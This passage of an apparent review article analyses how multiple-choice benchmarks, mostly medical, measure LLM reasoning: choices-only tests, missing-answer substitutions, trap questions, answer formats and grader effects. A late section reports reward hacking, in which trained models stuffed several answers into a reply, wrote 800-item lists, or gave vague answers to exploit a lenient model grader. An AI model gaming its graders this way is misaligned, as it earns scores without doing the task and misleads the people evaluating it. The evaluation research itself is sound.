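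With the question visible, reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. (Their introduction puts the number of improvements at 27.) In the choices-only test, it did so in 15 of 36. The published scores for six of the models, in percent, show how small those gains were:

| Choices only | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning |
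|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

These models already scored about 20 points above chance without reasoning. Reasoning added an average of 2.7 points on ARC and 2.0 on MMLU, but lowered the score in three of the 12 cases. Most of the models' above-chance accuracy on questions they can't see therefore doesn't depend on a written chain of thought.

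The counts of 25 and 15 exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A model that guesses changes its answers more between runs, which makes a small gain harder to detect. If reasoning changes the result on 300 of 1,000 questions, the net gain must exceed about 3.4 points to be significant, but if it changes only 100, two points are enough. Some of the 21 choices-only combinations without a significant gain may therefore have had a real gain of two or three points.

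On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of hard questions, GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same whether or not they could see the question when they answered directly. This suggests that the question hardly mattered. With reasoning, they scored noticeably higher when they could see the question, so reasoning made the benchmark a better test of these models.

The researchers also raised GPT-5 mini's effort from low to medium to high. Its reasoning chains became much longer, but its choices-only accuracy rose only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved similarly. Longer chains didn't significantly improve accuracy with the question visible either, which suggests that extra effort did little for these models on these questions. The result is therefore only weak evidence that extra effort helps models solve questions but not exploit the answer options.

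An experiment by Balepur and colleagues gives no support to the worry that rewarding a model for picking the right option, as DeepSeek did with R1, teaches it to exploit the options. They trained one version of a small Qwen2.5 model to give the right letter directly and rewarded another for chains of thought that ended in the right letter. The rewarded version gained more with the question visible than with it hidden, and without the question it did not do much better than the other version. The model had only 3 billion parameters, so the result doesn't settle the question for models the size of R1.

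### Is guessing the hidden question a flaw?

Balepur and colleagues sorted 180 choices-only chains of thought by strategy. The chains came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B, and half had led to a right answer. One researcher did the sorting, and a second independently labelled 20 chains and agreed on 93% of the labels. Chains that used shallow cues were significantly more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but not on MMLU.

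In one chain, the options were oil, coal, trees and aluminium. Gemini identified trees as the only renewable resource, inferred that the question was probably "Which of the following is a renewable resource?", and answered it correctly. Among ARC chains that guessed a question, the guess matched the real one in meaning in 83% of the successful chains and 9% of the failed ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues argue that this is abductive reasoning, or inference to the best explanation of the evidence, and that a model capable of it hasn't avoided the test.

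However, the 83% is partly circular. If a model picks trees for any reason, the natural question to invent is about renewable resources, which will match the original question because both have the same answer. A lucky pick justified afterwards would therefore look the same as a successful inference. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although no guess reproduced the original wording.

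Nananukul and Kejriwal provide a better check on memorization, using medical questions. In their reconstruction test, the best model recovered 26.8% of the questions from the options alone. Another model then reviewed 120 of the successful reconstructions twice. Both times, it rated 107 as inferable from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found none with a distinctive detail that could only have come from memory. So the ability to infer a question from its options, which Balepur and colleagues describe, also exists in medicine. However, the reconstruction prompt had asked for a minimal question without invented patient details, which makes the check for memorized details less sensitive.

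Being able to reconstruct a question may not raise exam scores much, though. Models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, but when Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely to answer it correctly than those that couldn't.

A model that can pick the right answer from the choices alone may still use the question when it has it. Balepur and colleagues looked at chains of thought for the same items with the question restored, and found that shallow cues usually appeared after the model had already solved the problem. In a question about a turtle, for instance, a model remarked that some speeds were too fast to be plausible. It would be better to measure the question's influence directly, and Cho, So and Lee propose a score for this in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (2026), based on how far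 adding the question shifts the probabilities a model assigns to the answers.

Exam writers care less about whether the model was clever than about whether the item can be fixed. One ARC question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini chose the engine because the other options belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the bottle and got it wrong. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, automates part of this review. It has a model answer from the choices alone and guess the question, and a grader then judges whether the guess matches the hidden question. Reviewers can then separate items that the model solved by inference from items with a giveaway.

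### How both results can be true

The two studies mostly measure different things. Working backwards through the syrup volumes requires both the options and the question, because nobody can check whether 10 ml is right without knowing the child's weight. The choices-only test therefore leaves out one of the most useful ways a reasoning model can use the options. A model could gain nothing from reasoning when the question is hidden and still gain a lot from seeing the options while it reasons. Balepur and colleagues tested only for the first gain, while the gap that Raman and colleagues measured includes both.

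The two studies do disagree about options-only accuracy. Raman and colleagues found that even the worst reasoning model beat the best ordinary model, whereas Balepur and colleagues found that switching reasoning on added only two or three points. The most likely explanation is that Raman and colleagues compared different models. Their reasoning group included newer models such as Qwen3, and their ordinary group included older ones such as Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. Both groups wrote out steps, so writing a chain of thought can't explain the reasoning group's 12.63-point lead. The lead reflects what the models had learned, and training for reasoning is only one possible source of that.

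If reasoning raises a model's score on a medical exam by ten points, the results from Balepur and colleagues suggest that at most two or three of those points come from tricks that use only the answer options. The number is perhaps lower, since a model that has solved the problem doesn't need the tricks. The results from Raman and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining points come from checking the options against the case. That share could be large for dose calculations. It is probably smaller for a question about which artery supplies the nose, because a model can't work backwards from the options unless it knows the anatomy.

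### A judges' exam without the questions

The closest recent test on professional material is Ovcharov's study of the Ukrainian exam for judges. One question is what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option, "perform minor everyday transactions", differs by one word from a wrong option, "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the real legal phrase without reading the question. That takes legal knowledge, but a judge must also know which rule applies to a case.

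Ovcharov tried to remove questions that a model can answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options for all 11,990 questions, in eight random orders, and Ovcharov discarded the questions it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance. But filtering with Haiku didn't stop stronger models from answering without seeing the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the remaining set, and in November 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most weaker models scored close to chance after a correction for their preference for certain answer letters.

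Memory of the published exam doesn't seem to explain these scores. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it, which they could do only if they had seen the exam, because the wrong options don't appear in the law. Gemini reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but when the question was hidden, it did no better on those items than on the others.

Rewriting the wrong options failed in a different way. When Ovcharov replaced them with true statements of law from other questions, the options-only accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. A score that far below chance still means that the options contain clues, because a test-taker could beat chance by avoiding the option that looks most likely. The only set without such clues was LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams whose options are references such as "i and iii" to statements in the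 question. Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8% on it with the questions hidden.

These results fit poorly with the idea that reasoning itself lets models exploit the answer options. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 1,363 tokens per item and stayed near chance, while Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning, did better. When Ovcharov told Sonnet to reason step by step with the question hidden, its accuracy on 400 items rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, a gain that was not statistically significant. With the question visible, the same instruction had produced a significant gain of 6.7 points. Ovcharov concludes that reasoning measurably helps only when the question is visible. However, 400 items are too few to show that the two gains differ, and the data are consistent with reasoning helping about equally in both conditions.

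### Newer medical models without the options

The 2026 results of Nananukul and Kejriwal appear to contradict Raman and colleagues, because the strongest model lost the least. GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 23.9 points when the options disappeared, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, fell by 32.6. After correcting for lucky guesses, the two have almost the same exploitation score, about 0.15. But GPT-5.6 Luna already knew more of the answers, so it had less room to benefit. It achieved 60% of the highest score open to it, and Llama only 29%. The stronger model got much more out of the options on the questions it couldn't answer alone, as Raman and colleagues would predict. (Some of that is legitimate, since not all of these questions make sense without options.)

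The models that lost the most also reasoned much less without the options. MedGemma 4B, MedGemma 27B and Qwen 3.5 9B lost 37 to 40 points, more than any of the other nine models, and had the largest drops in token use, about 90%. Qwen 3.5 9B went from roughly 5,700 tokens per question to 530, counting the prompt. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models like MedGemma rely more on options. These models may also have responded to questions without options as if asked for a quick reply. If so, telling them to reason first could recover some of the loss.

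Seven models in *ROUNDS* (2026) averaged 76.9% on medical questions with options and 57.0% when they had to give the diagnosis themselves. Across the five question sets, the loss ranged from 14.1 points on MedMCQA to 35.4 on a public set of skin cases. Nananukul and Kejriwal's models lost almost 36 points on MedMCQA. The two MedMCQA results may differ because a request for a diagnosis makes sense without options, while many other MedMCQA questions don't.

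Answer options can also make a case harder. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six difficult cases based on real patients, once as free response and once as multiple choice, with the same images and clinical question. In 16 of the 42 pairs of verdicts, the model passed in only one format, ten times with free response and six times with multiple choice. Six of those ten came from a single case of wear in the neck vertebrae, which all seven models passed with free response but only one passed with multiple choice. Six cases are too few to say which format is harder in general, but a model that fails a multiple-choice question may still give an acceptable answer when a doctor asks the same question without options.

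## Medical questions altered so that the familiar answer fails

Hiding the question or its options changes an exam so much that a low score is hard to interpret. Researchers can instead change only one detail, so that an answer the model has learned to give is no longer correct. A model that reasons from the patient's details should still answer correctly. In most of these experiments, reasoning models' scores fell less than those of other models, but the change often affected the question in ways the researchers didn't intend.

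### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions. All six were prompted to reason step by step, so the study compares models trained to reason with models that were only prompted to do so.

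| | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Altering the questions lowered the two reasoning models' accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points and the other four models' by 33.8. The paper's text and table disagree about the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so these figures follow the table, which has the raw counts. The clearest comparison is between R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which both answered 63 of the 68 original questions correctly. On the altered versions, R1 answered 57 correctly and Gemini answered 40.

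With only 68 questions, the order within each group means little. R1's fall amounts to six questions, and its published confidence interval, about 3 to 19 points, overlaps with o3-mini's. The intervals are only a rough guide because their endpoints are all multiples of 1/74, so they seem to be based on 74 questions instead of 68.

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) made the same kind of replacement in a much larger set of 1,259 MedQA questions and got similar results. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 83.1% to 41.7%, almost exactly as it had for Bedi and colleagues. The reasoning models again lost less, though more than R1 had. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b lost 19 percentage points, GPT-5 mini lost 22, gpt-oss-20b lost 24 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 33. GPT-5 mini and Gemini ran at a low reasoning setting to save money, so they might have lost less at a higher one.

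### Picking the best option or rejecting them all

An ordinary exam question asks which option is best, so a model can answer it by ranking the options. When the right answer is missing, the top-ranked option is always wrong, and the model must also judge whether that option is good enough. This is a different and often harder task, so Bedi and colleagues are not quite right to argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions on the grounds that the clinical reasoning is unchanged.

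In medicine, whether an answer is good enough can be a matter of degree. Suppose a question asks for the best treatment for a gout attack, and the answer is naproxen because colchicine has upset this patient's stomach before. If naproxen is removed from the options, colchicine is still a treatment for gout, so a model that picks it may have understood the case.

This is presumably why the clinician's review mattered. It removed almost a third of the questions. Cocchieri and colleagues describe no such review of their altered options, so some of the answers they count as errors may be defensible. Llama's fall was nearly identical in the two studies, which suggests that such answers aren't its main cause, but 68 questions are too few to be sure.

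Another weakness is that the new statement was the right answer to every altered question, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. Neither study included questions in which the statement appeared but was wrong. Raman and colleagues included such questions in their tests on general question sets. They found that reasoning models chose such a statement too readily when they couldn't see the question, but rarely chose it by mistake when they could. The advantage of reasoning models here could therefore come partly from a greater willingness to choose "none".

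Another result from Cocchieri and colleagues makes it unlikely, for at least two models, that a general preference for "None of the provided options" explains their choices. When the researchers hid the question and showed only the options, GPT-5 mini chose that option 3.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it 0.8% of the time. With the question visible, the models chose it 72.4% and 58.1% of the time, so something in the question must have led them to it.

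The opposite habit, assuming that one of the options must be right, seems common. MedGemma 4B, a small model that Google trained further on medical material, got 65.7% of the ordinary questions right but only 4.7% of the altered ones. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach models that the correct answer is always among the options, as it is in nearly every exam they learn from.

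Newer models still have this problem when they answer without reasoning. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, replaced the right answer in 2,382 questions and tested 23 models, including some from 2026, that had to answer immediately. Most had difficulty recognising that the right answer was missing, even when they were highly accurate on the original questions.

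### More wrong options, and other ways to decline

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) varied both the number of wrong options and the wording of the option that lets a model avoid choosing any of the others. It tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and a set of difficult cases from the journal JAMA that ask what the doctor should do next. The 15 open models answered 1,200 questions from each set, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Chat answered 400. Every model answered both directly and with an instruction to write out its reasoning.

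Guo and colleagues began each question with the right answer and one plausible wrong option, then added the other wrong options back one at a time. Accuracy fell with each addition. They interpret this as the extra options confusing the models, but guessing alone would produce much of the decline. Random guessing scores 50% with two options, 33% with three and 25% with four, so it loses 16.7 points and then 8.3. On MedQA, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model lost 14 points and then 7. The largest lost 7 and then 4, about what one would expect from a model that reliably answers a little over half the questions and guesses the rest. The JAMA cases are better evidence of confusion. On those, the largest Qwen 2.5 model lost 10 points and then about 7, but if guessing caused the whole first loss, it would explain only about 5 points of the second.

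Writing out steps did not reduce the loss from extra options. With three wrong options, it improved accuracy for 12 of the 17 models on MedQA, 10 on MedMCQA and only 7 on the JAMA cases. GPT-5.2 Chat lost 10 to 13 points on each set when told to reason, too much to be chance with 400 questions. Answer extraction found a letter in almost every output, but it could have picked the wrong one from a long discussion of the options.

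The researchers then removed the right answer, which made "None of the Above" the correct choice. On the JAMA cases with three wrong options, GPT-4o chose it about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 Chat about 50%. Averaged over all the models, written reasoning raised the rate of correct refusals by 8.5 points on MedMCQA, 4.0 on MedQA and 2.4 on the JAMA cases, while accuracy on the ordinary versions changed by 0.6, 0.7 and −2.0 points. Reasoning may therefore help models more with rejecting bad options than with finding good ones, though the gain was smallest on the JAMA cases, which are the most realistic.

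The wording of the refusal option mattered more than the reasoning did. GPT-5.2 Chat's refusals on the JAMA cases dropped from about 50% to 25% when the option was "I don't know", and to 20% when it was "I need assistance". All three wordings are safer for a patient than a wrong treatment, but they mean different things. If a model has worked out the right treatment and can't find it on the list, "I don't know" would be false.

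Another test offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", with instructions to choose the second when unsure. Models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases on average and a wrong option in 52% to 71%. These errors are harder to excuse, because a model that couldn't rule out the wrong options could have chosen "I don't know".

Guo and colleagues call the gap between accuracy and correct refusals the "humility deficit", and found that it generally widened as models got larger. Some of that widening is arithmetic, because the gap can't exceed a model's accuracy. A model with 30% accuracy, for example, can't have a gap of more than 30 points. As with the larger ReMedQA test, Guo and colleagues report no clinical review of the altered questions, and questions about what to do next are especially likely to have a second reasonable answer.

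### Traps for a habitual answer

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 100 questions called mARC. Each question is written to include a familiar cue that suggests a standard response, along with a detail that makes that response wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it no longer fits the Einstellung effect.

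In one question, a patient on blood thinners becomes less alert. The usual response is to scan the head for bleeding, but this patient has anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never formed, so the intended answer is to gather more information. Another question gives a blood pressure reading taken on the forehead, where blood pressure can't be measured. OpenAI's o1 failed that question and the later GPT-5.1 didn't, so a long chain of thought is not enough by itself to prevent such errors.

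On the altered questions, five physicians averaged 66%, with a confidence interval from 55% to 75%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, averaged 75.1% over 15 runs. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast were statistically indistinguishable from the physicians' score. All four models ran at their highest reasoning effort. The reasoning models clearly beat their non-reasoning counterparts, which had done badly on the same questions in earlier work. Warner and colleagues tested a much wider range of models, which averaged only 36.8%.

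These scores can fairly be described as roughly "human level". Shidara and colleagues give an interval for Claude of about one point either side, which can only reflect differences between runs. If the 100 questions are treated as a sample of possible traps, the margin is about 8.5 points. The physicians' average also depends heavily on which five took part.

The researchers looked separately at 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these, while Claude was reliably right on 55% and reliably wrong on 25%. This comparison favours the models because it includes only questions that most of the physicians missed.

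The test also has no matching versions of the questions without the trap, so the results can't show how much the trap lowered each model's score. Many of the cases are very unusual. For example, a doctor is unlikely ever to meet an anencephalic patient taking blood thinners. The test is good evidence that strong reasoning models notice a contradictory detail when the answer depends on it. In practice, such a detail might be one line in a long record, with nothing else in the case depending on it.

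### An exam about an organ that doesn't exist

*Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model can do with no relevant knowledge. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex, with its own anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded the physician's notes into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote a total of 488 four-option questions from the two books. The models under test never saw the textbooks.

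The models still averaged 63.8%. Two physicians answered 100 of the questions and each got 27%, about what guessing would give. They said they had mostly guessed because their medical knowledge didn't help.

DeepSeek-V3 took the exam under four conditions, and its average scores over the English and French versions show how little written reasoning contributed:

| | Direct answer | Told to reason |
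|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| Options only | 46.5% | 45.5% |

Seeing only the answer options raised accuracy about 21 points above guessing, and seeing the question as well added another 24. Reasoning didn't improve accuracy in either case, because its corrections were offset by new mistakes. When DeepSeek-V3 explained its choices, it made up facts about the Glianorex, assumed that its diseases behaved like real ones, or relied on exam technique. In one case, it reasoned that highly specific answers are often correct when the other choices are generic.

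This result weakens the case for treating 60% on a multiple-choice exam as proof of medical knowledge. The model had only such clues to go on here, and, as in Ovcharov's test on the judges' exam, reasoning did not clearly help it exploit them. But Griot and colleagues did not test any model trained to reason at length, so the result covers only reasoning that a prompt asks for.

A model using the same method would probably score below 63.8% on a real exam. Language models wrote the textbooks, the right answers and the wrong options, and other language models may easily recognise what they consider a plausible right answer. GPT-4 Turbo had partly written the exam it took. Human examiners try to make wrong options attractive to students who don't know the material. Even so, when Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions in MedQA, GPT-5 mini still scored 44.1%, close to DeepSeek-V3's score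 on the Glianorex options.

### Right on every version

Cocchieri and colleagues built two stricter measures, ReAcc and ReCon, from seven versions of each question. One version is the ordinary exam question. The other six move the right answer to position D, remove the option labels, replace the letters with Roman numerals, ask for the three wrong options, replace the right answer with "None of the provided options", or remove the options altogether. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven versions. ReCon is the share on which it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong.

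Averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU, GPT-5 mini had a mean accuracy of 84.4% across the versions but a ReAcc of only 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%. The results on MedQA show where much of the loss came from:

| MedQA | Right on the "None" version | Right on all seven | Right on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 72.4% | 65.9% | 81.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 73.0% | 62.4% | 74.8% |
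| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 61.9% | 49.4% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | 58.1% | 47.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7% | 34.0% | 61.0% |

A model's ReAcc can't be higher than its lowest score on any version of the questions, which for all five models was its score on the "None" version. Without that version, GPT-5 mini's lead over Llama shrinks from 32 points to 21. About a third of its "reliability" advantage therefore depends on the one change that most clearly turns the question into a different task.

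The share of questions a model gets right in every version also falls as testers add versions, even if none of them is especially difficult. If GPT-5 mini's errors on the seven versions were independent, it would have got 46% of the MedQA questions right in every version. It got 65.9%, so its errors cluster on certain questions and it answers the rest fairly reliably. The study ran each version only once, and only the reasoning models used settings with some randomness, so part of their inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs.

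With the question hidden, models exceeded 50% only on the MMLU questions, where GPT-5 mini scored 51.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 52.1%. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the three models tested scored between 37% and 44%. ReAcc with the question hidden drops to 5% or less on those two sets, which Cocchieri and colleagues take as proof that the models were using fragile shortcuts. But a model that can't see the question has no reason to choose "None", and models that rarely choose it can't get a high ReAcc.

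### What a leaked question would look like

MedQA has been public since 2020, so any of these models may have seen its questions and answers in training. Each kind of alteration would reveal a different form of memorisation.

GPT-5 mini scored 94.4% on the ordinary MedQA questions and 94.5% when the right answer was always D. This is strong evidence that it didn't rely on memorised answer letters, because a model that had memorised only the letters would fail when the answers moved. A model that had memorised the wording of the answers would still do well on that test, and also on versions without labels or options. GPT-5 mini scored 90.1% without options, so ReMedQA can't distinguish this kind of memory from knowledge.

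The "none of the above" test is a poor way to detect leaked questions, although Bedi and colleagues present it as a test of pattern matching. A model that has memorised the missing answer can detect its absence and choose "none". In ReMedQA and in the study by Du and colleagues, "none of the above" also took the right answer's old position, so a model that had memorised only the letter would still be marked correct. A large fall in accuracy could mean that the model has memorised the question and chooses the option closest to the missing answer, or just that it tends to choose a specific answer over "none".

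In CLEAR, a model that has memorised an answer should still choose it however many wrong options are added. The weaker models' accuracy fell steadily as options were added, which suggests that they hadn't memorised many answers, but a strong model whose accuracy stayed flat might know the medicine or remember the question. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) replaced the wrong options on questions that came with images. With the image hidden, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 20% when irrelevant options replaced all four wrong ones. If it had remembered the right answers, new wrong options shouldn't have lowered its accuracy that much. It was probably using the original set of options to guess what the image showed.

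The mARC questions are public, so models trained since their release could have seen them. Such exposure would lead models to answer confidently, consistently and correctly on questions that most physicians miss, and Shidara and colleagues offer this same pattern as evidence of flexible reasoning. The Glianorex avoids this problem for the models in the original study because nobody had written about the invented organ before. Testers of newer models would need to invent another one.

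### Which changes reasoning models withstand

Reordering or relabelling the answer options now does little harm to accuracy. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) shuffled the options of 100 MedQA questions, which changed accuracy by no more than five points for three of four recent reasoning models. However, reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary for this stability. In tests by Du and colleagues on 8,742 questions and other medical tasks, relabelling or reordering changed accuracy by less than a point for two recent models that answered without reasoning first, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B.

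Reasoning models have a clearer advantage when the instructions change. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, told 16 models that more than one option could be correct. The reasoning models o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 stayed above 90% on MedQA, while the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%.

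In the next stage, Pan and colleagues took 100 questions for each model that it had answered correctly, and used an automated attacker to alter them for up to five rounds. The attacker could add distracting stories, misleading suggestions, impossible measurements or more wrong options, and it chose its next change after seeing the model's reply. The median model ended up wrong on 94% of the questions, and the most robust, o4-mini, on 69%. R1 and o4-mini generally took longer to fail than the others.

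These rates sound worse than they are because a single wrong answer in any round counted as a failure. A model with an independent 21% chance of failing each round would fail 69% of the time over five rounds, and one with a 43% chance would fail 94% of the time. The test also started only with correct answers, so every changed answer counted against the model. Still, changing a fifth of answers each round would be a serious problem in a long consultation.

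Changes to the patient's details are harder to assess. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) edited clinically meaningful facts in medical questions, and in 73% of cases the model's chain of thought didn't reflect the new fact and its answer stayed the same. The figure for a version of DeepSeek-R1 was 51%. But two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible after 98.5% of the edits behind these failures, so keeping it was usually not a mistake, even though the model didn't consider in its chain of thought whether the new fact mattered.

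Reasoning models cope well with new labels, a new order or a changed instruction, and the strongest handle traps about as well as the few physicians tested. They still often fail when the right answer is missing, when the only correct response is to admit uncertainty, or when someone keeps pressuring them. The evidence that they do better than other models comes mostly from sets of 68 to 100 questions. ReMedQA is much larger, but two of its four reasoning models ran at low effort. The studies that compared a model with itself, CLEAR and the Glianorex exam, found much smaller benefits, but mostly used models that had not been trained to reason at length.

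## The same medical question answered by letter, short text or free advice

Researchers can keep a question's medical content and change only the form of the answer, whereas removing the right option changes what the question tests. Scores can differ by tens of points depending on whether a model replies with a letter, a diagnosis in its own words or advice to the patient, although a model that knows what is wrong with the patient should do about equally well on all three. Part of the difference comes from how a program or another model reads the reply.

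### One model, several scores

In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, later retitled *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models for answers in three forms: a letter, a short answer, and a list of possible answers ranked from most to least likely. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, the text half of MedXpertQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro. For short answers and lists, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the questions to make sense without their options and dropped those it classified as unsuitable.

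Google's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 58.7% when it answered by letter. Its short answers averaged 10.9% when a program required the exact wording of the reference answer, and 49.2% when GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the meaning matched. When it wrote a ranked list, the list included the right answer 68.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average letter score is misleading, though. The model scored 94.3% on MedQA, 76.7% on MMLU-Pro and 44.9% on MedXpertQA, but only 18.8% on MedMCQA, where guessing would get 25%. All 15 models scored below 25% on MedMCQA by letter, and the smallest, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, scored highest. A model that gets 94% on US exam questions shouldn't do worse than chance on Indian ones, so the MedMCQA answer key was probably faulty. Without MedMCQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 72.0% by letter and 50.7% by graded short answer, a drop of 21 points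 instead of nine.

This also weakens one of the paper's conclusions. Seven of the 15 models scored over three points higher with graded short answers than with letters, which the researchers took as a sign that smaller open models depend less on the format. Without MedMCQA, only three models do, all from the Qwen2.5 family. One of these, the 7-billion-parameter version, scored 18.0% on MedQA by letter, although Huang and colleagues measured 61.5% for the same model. Most likely, the software couldn't find the letter in many of its answers.

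### How the grader changes the gap

MedQA is the best dataset for comparing the formats because 1,233 of its 1,273 test questions remained after the rewriting, compared with only about a third of the MedMCQA questions. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on MedQA, with exploitation scores calculated assuming four options per question.

| Form of answer and marking | Accuracy | Fall from the letter score | Exploitation score |
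|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 94.3% | | |
| Short answer, exact match | 17.5% | 77 points | 0.56 |
| Short answer, model grader | 54.7% | 40 points | 0.28 |
| First item of a ranked list, model grader | at least 63% | at most 31 points | at most 0.22 |

With exact match, the model seems to lose four-fifths of its ability when the answer options are removed. Most of that apparent loss comes from differences in wording, because the program ignored capitalization but marked an answer wrong if it differed from the reference in any other way. Exact match can also reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5 14B scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 mini with exact match, 10.4% to 9.3%, but GPT-4.1 mini scored higher with the model grader, 47.0% to 45.3%.

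The last row of the table comes from a second measure of the lists, the mean reciprocal rank. A list earns 1 if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and nothing if it is missing:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the position of the right answer in the list for question $i$. A list without the right answer scores zero. On MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists contained the right answer 78.5% of the time, and their mean reciprocal rank was 70.9%. A list with the right answer below first place scores at most 1/2. If $p$ is the percentage of lists with the right answer in first place, then $70.9 \le p + (78.5 - p)/2$, so $p$ is at least 63%.

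Oddly, the grader accepted the first answer in the model's list more often than the model's single answer to the same questions, which it accepted just 54.7% of the time. Taveekitworachai and colleagues argue that models can often produce the right answer but fail to select the one in the exam's answer key. Here, however, the model did select that answer when it wrote a list, by putting it first.

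The instructions are a more likely explanation. The list prompt limited each line to the answer, without explanation, while the short-answer prompt required only a final answer in a box. The grader was instructed to reject replies that were too long, too broad or contained more than one answer, so a reply that gave the right diagnosis and then its probable cause could fail. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the same pattern on MedQA. On MedMCQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first list item did worse than its short answer, but that dataset's answer key is doubtful.

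The grading may have been too generous elsewhere. On MedXpertQA, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 picked the right letter 9% of the time, about what guessing gives with ten options, yet the grader accepted 33% of its short answers. A model that can write the answer to a third of the questions should be able to recognise it in a list. Some of its letter answers may have been unreadable, but rewriting the questions probably also raised its short-answer score. GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer when it rewrote each question and was allowed to add clarifying information to make only that answer fit, so it may have added hints.

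### What models learn from a grader

The researchers also trained their own models, some of which learned to exploit the marking. One version of Qwen2.5 7B earned a reward whenever the reference answer appeared anywhere in its short reply, so it learned to put several answers in the box. Because the model grader rejects such replies, the trained model scored 25.2% on short answers, down from 43.2% before training.

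Another reward gave full marks to any list that contained the right answer. Qwen3 4B trained this way scored 71.6% on lists, above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lists averaged 800 items, and the right answer, when included, appeared around ninth on average. No doctor could use such a list, but a score based only on whether the right answer is present would rank this model first.

A model grader can be exploited as well. When the researchers rewarded answers using a model grader with shortened instructions, the trained model began to write vague answers or group several answers together. It received high rewards in training, but under the full grading rules its mean reciprocal rank was 26.2%, compared with 48.7% for a model trained with the longer instructions.

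### Step-by-step prompts and missing answers

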